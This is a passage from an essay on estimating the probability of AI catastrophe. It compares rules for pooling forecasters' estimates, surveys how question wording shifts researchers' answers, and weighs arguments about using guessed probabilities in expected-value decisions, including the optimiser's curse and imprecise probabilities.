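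Social pressure wouldn't account for all of those last four points, because a careful person's estimate is also some evidence. To measure the pressure, the researchers could split the fourth group again and have half answer privately and half in front of the others. Any movement in the public half beyond that in the private half would come from being watched.

### Agreement and accuracy

Discussion should make a group's forecasts more accurate when its members converge by sharing good evidence, but it can also make them more confident in a shared mistake. The short-term questions in the 2022 tournament provide a rare chance to check whether accuracy improved, since 38 of the 172 had answers by mid-2025.

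The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, on questions about subjects such as AI, renewable energy, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, and experts 24.6%.

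A few surprises of this kind don't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The AI questions were also related, since one period of unexpectedly fast progress would have pushed up many of the results together. Surprises on these questions are therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of independent surprises would be.

Forecasters can come to agree without becoming more accurate. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal in 2035 and the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. If the two groups had argued until they all settled on 2032, the discussion would have looked successful, but their forecast would have been seven years late and the experts would have moved further from the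 truth.

Accuracy on the short-term questions doesn't show whose view of extinction to trust, either. The experts' probability of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', yet the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most accurate people within each group might still be unusually worried or unusually calm, and comparing the groups can hide that.

On the AI questions alone, the more worried group forecast more accurately. That is some evidence in its favour, but the questions measured how fast AI would improve, and the groups' disagreement about catastrophe was largely about what would happen afterwards. For example, the superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.21%. Raising the first, on timelines, from 80% to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would increase the product only to 0.26%.

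Faster progress might also leave society less time to respond, which would raise the later probabilities in the chain. The short-term questions about AI benchmarks can't test that. Whether a forecaster was ten years wrong about the mathematics medal or predicted it to the month, they could still be right or wrong about whether people would contain a dangerous system.

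## Combining the estimates of several people

After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were still about 20 percentage points apart. Getting one figure from a divided group requires a formula, and the choice of formula can change the result a great deal. For example, ten of Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities of catastrophe that combine to 12.4%, 2.8% or 1.5% under three common rules.

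### The rules

The simplest rule is to take the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. Another is to take the median, which is the middle probability when they are listed in order, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of people is even.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. To pool the forecasts of *n* people, multiply their odds, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability:

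O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears a probability of 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds, 1/99 and 1/9, is 0.0335, which gives a pooled probability of 3.2%.

Some forecasters then extremise the result, which means pushing it away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, a pooled forecast of 80% rises to 89%, and one of 3.2% falls to 0.6%.

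These are the results for all ten reviewers, then without the lowest answer (Thorstad's 0.00002%) or without the highest (Kokotajlo's 65%).

| Rule | All ten | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.4% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| The same, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

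Kokotajlo's estimate alone accounts for more than half of the arithmetic mean. Thorstad's barely affects it, because an answer of 1% instead of one in a trillion would raise the mean by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Under the geometric mean of odds, Thorstad's estimate lowers the group's probability by more than two thirds. If he had answered exactly zero, the group's probability would be zero whatever the other nine believed.

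### What each rule preserves

A pooled probability should at least obey the ordinary rules of probability, so forecasters who use a geometric mean apply it to odds. *aggregating forecasts* gives the example of one person who puts the chance of rain at 80% and another who puts it at 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which add up to only 93.5%. Using odds gives 95.2% and 4.8%, which add up to 100%.

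The geometric mean of odds can still distort the total when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to a catastrophe from AI takeover and 19% to one from human misuse of AI, and another gives 19% and 1%. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, both forecasters put the total at 20%. Pooling each outcome separately gives 4.6% for each and 9.3% in total, less than half the 20% they agree on. The arithmetic mean gives 10% for each, which preserves the 20% total.

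The median can fail in the same way. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, even though one of the three must happen.

When people agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, the geometric mean of their odds gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities generally doesn't. Suppose two people put an event at 10% and 50%, then learn something that both consider four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by 4, moving to 31% and 80%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 25% before the update and 57% after it, and multiplying the pooled odds by 4 also gives 57%. The arithmetic mean of the original probabilities is 30%, which updates to 63%, but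 averaging the two updated probabilities gives 55%.

This counts against the arithmetic mean only if both people deserve equal trust after the news, and they may not. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.8 if the event was going to happen and 0.2 if it wasn't. Before seeing it, the first person would have given the evidence a probability of 0.26 and the second 0.50, so the second predicted it better. If we weight the two people in proportion to those probabilities, the mean of their updated forecasts is 63%, the same as if we had averaged their original forecasts equally and then updated.

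### Evidence from settled questions

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median, and extremising it (moving it closer to 0% or 100%) made it more accurate still. David Seaver had earlier found little difference between pooling rules in an experiment with 11 groups of four people answering 100 trivia questions. His participants' probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules give similar results.

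A larger comparison used 847 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It measured accuracy with two scores, both of which are lower for better forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The log score penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights |
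|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 |
| The same, extremised with a power of 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean on every measure, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule. The rule that breaks the laws of probability did best, partly because it gives slightly lower figures than the geometric mean of odds and Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes. It might do worse with forecasters who tend to underestimate it.

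The case for extremising also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that doubles the odds. Each says 67%, but someone with all three clues should say 89%, so the pooled forecast should be moved up. If all three found the same clue, it should stay at 67%.

Extremising Metaculus forecasts with a power of 2.5 was too strong by the log score, while a later test found that a power of 1.5 improved the results. However, some power would always have improved past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. By the site's own measure, the community was underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards. When a forecaster repeatedly chose the best power for the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, the results for the most recent 200 or so questions were about the same as without extremising.

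Extremising forecasts of rare events is even riskier. Suppose the three people start at 1% instead of 50%. Each finds a separate clue and moves to 2%, and the right answer given all three clues is 7.5%. Extremising with a power of 1.5 lowers the forecast to 0.3%, when it should rise, because it moves forecasts away from 50% rather than away from where people started.

Results from settled questions may not apply to AI catastrophe for other reasons too. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it doesn't show how to treat an answer outside that range, like Thorstad's. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than 3 percentage points when everyone's probability is between 10% and 90%, but for the ten reviewers they differ by a factor of eight.

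The outcome will also probably be weak evidence about which rule was right. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, that will favour the pooled figure of 1.5% over 12.4% by only 0.985 to 0.876, or 1.12 to 1. Comparing the rules' accuracy would require a long list of similar questions, which nobody has.

### Pooling Taylor and MacAskill

Taylor's rows for 2035 multiply to 0.275 and MacAskill's to 0.068. With only two people, the arithmetic mean and the median are both 0.171. The odds are 0.378 and 0.073, and their geometric mean is 0.166, which corresponds to a probability of 0.143.

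We could also average each row first and then multiply:

0.8325 × 0.965 × 0.4225 × 0.483 = 0.164

Averaging the two finished products gives 0.171, which is the right answer for someone who thinks that either Taylor or MacAskill is right about everything and gives each a 50% chance. The 0.164 suits someone who thinks that one might be right about values and the other about reflection, and who gives each a 50% chance on every row independently. The first figure is higher mainly because Taylor is more optimistic in both of the last two rows. Her own product always combines her two high numbers, but choosing independently for each row often pairs one of them with a low number from MacAskill.

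Averaging each author's final product seems better here, because each row is conditional on the same author's earlier rows. Combining Taylor's first row with MacAskill's third gives a conditional probability that neither of them stated.

The method also affects how much better 2035 looks than 2027.

| Method | 2027 | 2035 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the products | 0.127 | 0.171 | 1.35 |
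| Arithmetic mean of each row, then multiplied | 0.118 | 0.164 | 1.39 |
| Geometric mean of the products | 0.096 | 0.137 | 1.43 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.099 | 0.143 | 1.44 |

Taylor's ratio is 1.31 and MacAskill's is 1.56. The geometric mean of the products gives the two ratios equal weight. The arithmetic mean weights each ratio by its 2027 figure, so Taylor's gets 83% of the weight because her figure is nearly five times his. Forethought avoided choosing between the two means by reporting a range, saying that the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027.

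Someone unsure which of the two is right should use the arithmetic mean to set the threshold. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.00171 on average in the 2035 scenario and 0.00127 in the 2027 scenario, so they should prefer 2027 if they can lower the risk there by more than 1.35 points for every point they could lower it in 2035. It makes sense for Taylor's ratio to count for more, since much more is at stake if she is right.

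### What no formula can repair

That reasoning applies only if 0.275 and 0.068 are answers to the same question. If MacAskill's figure is lower mostly because he has a stricter standard for good-enough values, then their average, 0.171, isn't the probability of a near-best future on either standard. The remedy is to ask both authors to score the same list of futures before pooling their answers.

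Pooling can't correct an error that people share, either. Both authors assumed a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power under Chinese dominance. If that risk should be 25%, both totals for 2035 are too low, and their mean should be 0.185 instead of 0.171. Since the authors worked on the note together, their agreement on 50% adds little support for that figure.

The right way to combine estimates can depend heavily on where each person's information comes from. In one card game, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and say the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and the right pooled probability is 100%. Every rule described above gives 50%. To do better, we have to know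 how each person arrived at their number.

The choice of respondents can also determine the result. In the 2023 collaboration, the final mean was 23.8% among the eleven concerned participants and 0.46% among the eleven sceptics, which gives an overall mean of 12.1%. With the same group means, the overall mean would have been 16.0% if there had been twice as many concerned participants as sceptics, and 8.2% if there had been twice as many sceptics as concerned participants.

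The median of all 22 estimates is about 2.2%, a figure that hardly anyone in either group would defend. It falls between the sceptics' highest estimate, 2%, and the concerned participants' lowest, 2.4%.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) put the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. It was an entry to an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, whose own estimate was around 15%. Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that people would invent AGI but did not set a 2070 deadline.

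Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each premise separately, then multiplies the answers together. It repeats this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

The results are skewed because one low answer greatly reduces the product and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% lowers the product to 1.3%, while a fifth answer of 100% leaves it at 13%.

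Bates compared the 1.6% with 18.7%, which comes from pooling the answers to each question by the geometric mean of odds and then multiplying. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated results. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, close to the 9.74% obtained by multiplying the arithmetic means of the survey answers. These two figures nearly match because, when the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however skewed the results are. The simulation therefore did not lower the mean, although comparing 1.6% with 18.7% makes it look as if accounting for uncertainty had removed most of the risk.

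Readers also objected to mixing different people's answers. One gave the example of a person who assigns 10% to each of six steps and another who assigns 99% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick one of their two answers at random for each step, the average falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next, and mixing the answers loses this correlation.

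The same thing happened in the survey, though less dramatically.

| How the answers were multiplied | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers drawn from random respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |

Bates replied that the correlations between answers were mostly weak and would not change the main finding that low-risk worlds are more common than high-risk ones. That seems right, but the arithmetic mean is much more sensitive to these correlations, and keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles it.

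The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. Almost all the respondents gave more than 1.6% when asked directly for the overall risk, so the figure is a strange summary of what they believed.

### The mean over one's uncertainty

The comparison with aliens explains much of the confusion. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The average number would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone, so the average is little help in judging whether we are. In the AI case, however, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, and by the law of total probability its mean is the probability of catastrophe.

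If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the median risk is 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds with the same weights is 0.2%, and the mean is 5.09%. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. If 1,000 civilisations faced this choice, about 900 would have a risk of 0.1% and 100 would have a risk of 50%. Without the safeguard, they would suffer about 0.9 + 50 = 50.9 catastrophes, at a cost of 5,090 units. With it, they would pay 1,000. A civilisation that used the median would refuse to pay 1 unit for the safeguard, because it would expect to lose only 0.1 units without it.

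Bates is right that the mean leaves out something important. If a test that took 0.5 units could show each of the 1,000 civilisations which situation it was in, together they would spend 500 units on tests and 100 on safeguards in the dangerous cases, and lose about 90 to catastrophes in the safe ones. That total of about 690 is less than the 1,000 they would spend to protect everyone. Someone who knew only the mean risk of 5.09%, and not the spread of possible risks, could not work out that the test was worth using. Until such a test exists, though, whether to use the safeguard depends on the mean.

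Averaging experts' probabilities is correct only if the quantity we care about changes in proportion to the probability. Otherwise, we have to calculate the outcome for each probability first and then average the outcomes. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution collapses at 10% and 0.1%, and we want to estimate how long it will last. It should last about 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is, so its expected lifespan is about 505 years. Using the mean chance of 5.05% would instead give about 20 years.

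The arithmetic mean of several people's forecasts also isn't always the mean over one's own uncertainty. The two are equal if exactly one person has the right model of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. But if an insider says 0.1% because of solid evidence that an outsider who says 10% lacks, the insider's forecast should count for much more, and a decision-maker who knows this might settle near 0.1%. She should use that number in her expected-value calculation, since it already reflects her view of both forecasters.

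## Whether illegible guesses should guide expected-value decisions

Someone who has heard every expert and settled on a probability may be unable to say exactly how she reached it. Most of the numbers in these expected-value calculations are like that, including the ones Taylor called illegible guesses. They have no steps to check, but researchers can check whether people give similar answers when the wording or format of a question changes.

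### Wording and format

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
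| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people asked about losing control gave higher answers on average. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture.

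Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that all three medians were 5% or 10%. The medians are stable enough to refute the claim that AI researchers consider the danger negligible. But the difference between 5% and 10% matters in an expected-value calculation, because doubling the risk doubles the value of any effort that removes a fixed share of it.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median for the general question had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A median can jump even when few people change their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. For example, if 51 people in 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two people switch from 5% to 10%.

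The wording of the question also had a large effect on the dates. The median was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

The largest known effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates about human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. The institute also tried a version that asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

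If the risk of extinction is 5%, a programme that removes a hundredth of that risk would save four million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. If the risk is 1 in 15 million, the programme would save about five. A government that pays up to $10 million to prevent one death would spend up to $40 trillion on the programme in the first case and $53 million in the second.

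Grace doubts that this effect undermines her survey. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest, despite having had more time to compare AI with other unlikely disasters. She knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and says nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate.

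These are good reasons to think that AI researchers don't secretly mean one in a million, but they don't rule out a smaller bias. People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one cause, an end-of-scale effect. Someone whose considered answer would be 0.1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by at most 0.1, so random errors raise the average.

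Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Grace's figures address the related worry that alarmed people were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else. But people who have hardly considered a subject may be the most easily influenced by how a question is worded, so their answers can't settle whether the wording matters.

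It is often impossible to separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of who answers it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a version of the general question was between 40% and 60% at a public Harvard University event. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. The organisers also added a condition that AI development continue "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

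### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI risk probabilities are too unreliable for governments to use. They consider three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past cases, calculating from a theory that has passed tests, and trusting a forecaster with a good record. They argue that none of these is available for AI catastrophe.

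As shown above, the choice of similar cases greatly changes the answer. Nuclear engineering offers an example of a usable theory. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that divided a reactor accident into failures of individual parts, such as pumps and valves, and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method requires engineers to identify in advance the ways a system can fail, which they can't do for AI systems that work in open-ended settings. Carlsmith's six premises are similar in form to the reactor study, but there is no known failure rate for "disempowerment".

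A forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't help much in judging her forecasts of rare events. Suppose she gives 1% to each of many disasters whose true probability is 0.01%. She exaggerates the danger a hundredfold, but after 100 questions her record will almost certainly look excellent, because a forecaster who is right to say 1% should expect about one disaster and will quite often see none. Showing with much confidence that she was exaggerating would take about 300 settled questions, since even if 1% were right, there would be a 5% chance of no disaster in that many.

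Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback and the lack of good short-term proxies as the central difficulties in judging existential risk. Accuracy on short-term questions can't replace that feedback, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

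The best reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. Grace argues that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is making a large bet on how beneficial and how harmful the technology will be. Officials who set aside the researchers' guesses will rely on unwritten guesses of their own, which may be worse. The lack of a well-founded probability also doesn't justify acting as if the probability were zero.

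Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a probability estimate reasonable people can reject isn't such a reason. Governments can instead choose policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk, such as improving defences against cyberattacks.

I find their case strongest for costly laws and weakest for private choices.

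A law also binds people who think the danger is imaginary, and they can fairly ask for more justification than one person's guess of 20%. Taylor and MacAskill were writing for researchers and donors, who are free to spend their own time and money on a hunch.

### Pulling estimates towards a prior

Even unbiased guesses can mislead people who take them at face value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that a noisy estimate of how much good something does should be combined with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

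Suppose that projects of a certain kind do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and follow a bell curve. A rough calculation for a speculative project gives 10 units, with an error whose standard deviation is 3. The weight on the calculation is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

The adjusted estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 1.9. A better-understood project has an estimate of 3 units, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its weight is therefore 0.8, and its adjusted estimate is 1 + 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 2.6. After adjustment, the better-understood project is the better choice, even though its original estimate was less than a third of the other's.

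The same adjustment shrinks 2035's advantage in Taylor's table. Her figures make a future without takeover worth 1.31 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as in 2027, and the earlier error test gave the logarithm of that ratio a standard deviation of 0.357. If someone expected the two dates to be equally good before seeing her table, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale, her estimate gets a weight of 0.41 and the ratio falls to about 1.12. A researcher who could remove 1.2 times as much risk by preparing for 2027 as by preparing for 2035 should then choose 2027, though the original ratio favors 2035.

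The prior is the weak point because it is often another illegible guess. Its shape can matter as much as its average. Suppose 99% of projects do 1 unit of good and 1% do 10. The average and standard deviation are almost the same as before, at 1.09 and 0.90. But an estimate of 10 with the same error is 90 times as likely for a project that does 10 units as for one that does 1. The estimate therefore raises the chance that the project does 10 units from 1% to 48%, and its expected value is 5.3 units rather than 1.9.

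People who think a few efforts do far more good than the rest should therefore lower high estimates much less than people who expect a bell curve. Many charities have measured results, which provide some evidence about which view is right, but there is very little such evidence for efforts to influence a technology that will arrive once.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value creates a further problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average even if the estimates as a group are not.

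Suppose a donor compares ten programmes that would each save exactly 100 lives, and her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 30. Her highest estimate will average about 146 lives. With 100 programmes it would average about 175, so the more programmes she compares, the more she will tend to overestimate the one that scores best.

Taylor and MacAskill compared only three dates, but their estimates are noisy. If Taylor's guesses in her last two rows have errors of about ten percentage points, each of her totals is uncertain by roughly a quarter. If the three dates were equally good and the errors independent, the date with the highest total would lead the second-highest by about a quarter on average. Her total for 2035 is 31% higher than her total for 2027, only slightly more than the lead chance alone would produce.

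If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else favours any option, 2035 is still the best bet because it has the highest estimate. The curse does harm when someone compares the winner with a cost, or with an option whose value is better known. The donor above might pay to save 146 lives and save only 100, or turn down a reliable programme that saves 120. Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate towards a prior before choosing, so their remedy also depends on finding a good prior, which is difficult.

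### When the evidence supports only a range

Some philosophers think people shouldn't insist on a single number in the first place. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever". *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) cites this remark as an example of scepticism about subjective probability. In a modern version of the view, weak evidence may justify only a set of probabilities, such as everything from 2% to 20%.

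Suppose a safety project does 100 units of good if a certain danger is real and none otherwise. If the danger's probability is between 2% and 20%, the project's expected value is between 2 and 20 units. It is better than a project certain to do 1 unit at every probability in that range. Compared with a project certain to do 5 units, it is better at 20% but worse at 2%, so the two are unranked. They aren't equally good, because then raising the certain project from 5 units to 6 would make it the better choice, and at 6 units the two are still unranked.

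Hilary Greaves (2016) discusses how this might apply to the distant effects of our actions. She says we face complex cluelessness when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Delaying AI could be an example, since it gives safety researchers more time but may also make China more likely to lead. Andreas Mogensen argues that, if we count all the long-run effects, we may be unable to rank giving to a malaria charity above giving to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that nobody has thought of many of the outcomes that matter, so we can't give them precise probabilities. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone's good may not favour any of our options over the others.

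Even narrow ranges can leave Taylor's dates unranked. Suppose we replace each of her four guesses for 2027 and 2035 in the last two rows with a range and let each guess fall anywhere within its range. With 3 points on either side, 2035 is better for every combination of guesses, but with 4 points, 2027 is better for some. Someone who holds this view and can't narrow the guesses to within about 4 points should say that the table doesn't rank the two dates. As in the error test, the ranges would affect the ranking less if the guesses moved together.

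Adam Elga objected in 2010 that people who use probability ranges can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a person is offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. She loses $10 on the first if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. On the second, she wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. But if her range runs from 10% to 80%, each bet is better than nothing at one end of the range and worse at the other, so she may decline both.

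Defenders reply that she can plan ahead and take the pair. That works if she knows both bets are coming, but people who make a series of decisions about AI usually don't know what they will be offered next.

A practical reply is also available, that people still have to choose. A donor who can't rank two projects must give to one, split the money or keep it, and each option has unknown long-run effects. DiGiovanni can accept this, because he doesn't claim that doing nothing is better. His view implies that if the donor picks the safety project, she can't justify her choice by its expected value for the whole future, though she may have other reasons, such as its effects on people alive today.

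### The defence of explicit numbers

People who choose without stating a probability still act as if it were above or below some threshold. If a safeguard costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100, a company that cares only about expected cost and declines to pay is acting as if the risk is below 1%. Its managers may never have thought about a percentage, so asking whether they really believe the risk is that low gives them a chance to notice a mistake. But their choice doesn't show how far below 1% they would put the risk, and a company with other concerns, such as its reputation, may have declined for reasons unrelated to the risk.

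Describing probabilities in words can hide disagreements that numbers would expose. In 1961, American military planners told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who had chosen the phrase, later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. He believed his wording had contributed to the disaster, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* suggests that a number might have prevented it. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, recommend tournaments partly because participants can't use such phrases to avoid making a clear forecast.

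Numbers also make estimates easier to check. Readers can see that Taylor's total for 2045 doesn't match her rows, and that MacAskill's lower total comes mainly from one row. If both had written only that a good future was "somewhat more likely" with arrival in 2035, readers couldn't have seen either of these things.

Critics answer that numbers can look like measurements, and that people then repeat them without the doubts. For example, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers in 2023. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models mostly reproduce what people have written. A reader who took their agreement as new evidence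 for 10% would be counting the same human guesses twice.

The best evidence that guesses can carry information comes from geopolitical tournaments. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts to match the vague phrases that intelligence analysts use, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters' answers became less accurate even when rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points. These forecasters often couldn't have explained why they said 37% rather than 40%, but such differences still carried information.

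Ordinary forecasters in Mellers's test lost little accuracy even when she rounded their forecasts to the nearest 20 percentage points, so their finer distinctions were mostly noise. The superforecasters had also received feedback on many questions that settled within about a year, which nobody gets on how good the far future will be. So the tournaments show that unexplained numbers aren't always worthless, but they give no reason to trust the difference between Taylor's 65% and 57% probabilities of good-enough values.

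Some decisions don't depend on such small differences. Suppose the estimates for two options have independent errors, and that one standard deviation is a factor of 3 on a logarithmic scale. If one option scores ten times as high as the other, the probability that it is better is about 93%. If it scores 1.31 times as high, the probability is 57%. These figures assume that nothing else favours either option.

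### What each use of a guess requires

How reliable a guess must be depends on how people use it. Sometimes people only want to say what they think. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, puts the chance of human extinction at no less than 10% and calls that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His point holds whether the right number is 10% or 20%. A guess used this way needs to be honest, and it should be fairly stable from day to day and across wordings. If he said 10% in one format and one in a million in another, listeners wouldn't know what he believed.

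People can also use guesses to find out which questions matter, which requires knowing roughly how much each factor affects the result. If Taylor's 96% for avoiding other catastrophes in the 2035 scenario were really 90%, her total would fall by about 6%. If her 65% for good-enough values were really 55%, the total would fall by 15%, and replacing it with MacAskill's 19.5% would cut the total by 70%. Researchers who want to improve the estimate should therefore study values first, even if every number in the table is some way off. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using AGI forecasts to organise scenarios and plans rather than as exact figures to optimise around.

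Choosing between options is the most demanding use of a guessed probability, because the errors must be small compared with the difference between the options. The choice also usually depends on how much an action would change the probability, which can be harder to guess than the probability itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Two people who both put the chance of AI takeover at 20% could disagree about whether to fund a safety programme, because one thinks it would lower the chance to 19% and the other thinks it would do nothing.

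By this standard, the estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 are good enough to show that the comparison should include the quality of a surviving future, but not good enough to choose between 2027 and 2035 for someone whose other reasons are closely balanced. Someone who thinks she can remove three times as much risk by preparing for 2027 hardly needs the estimates to be accurate, since three is far above either author's ratio.

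### Practices that make guesses more useful

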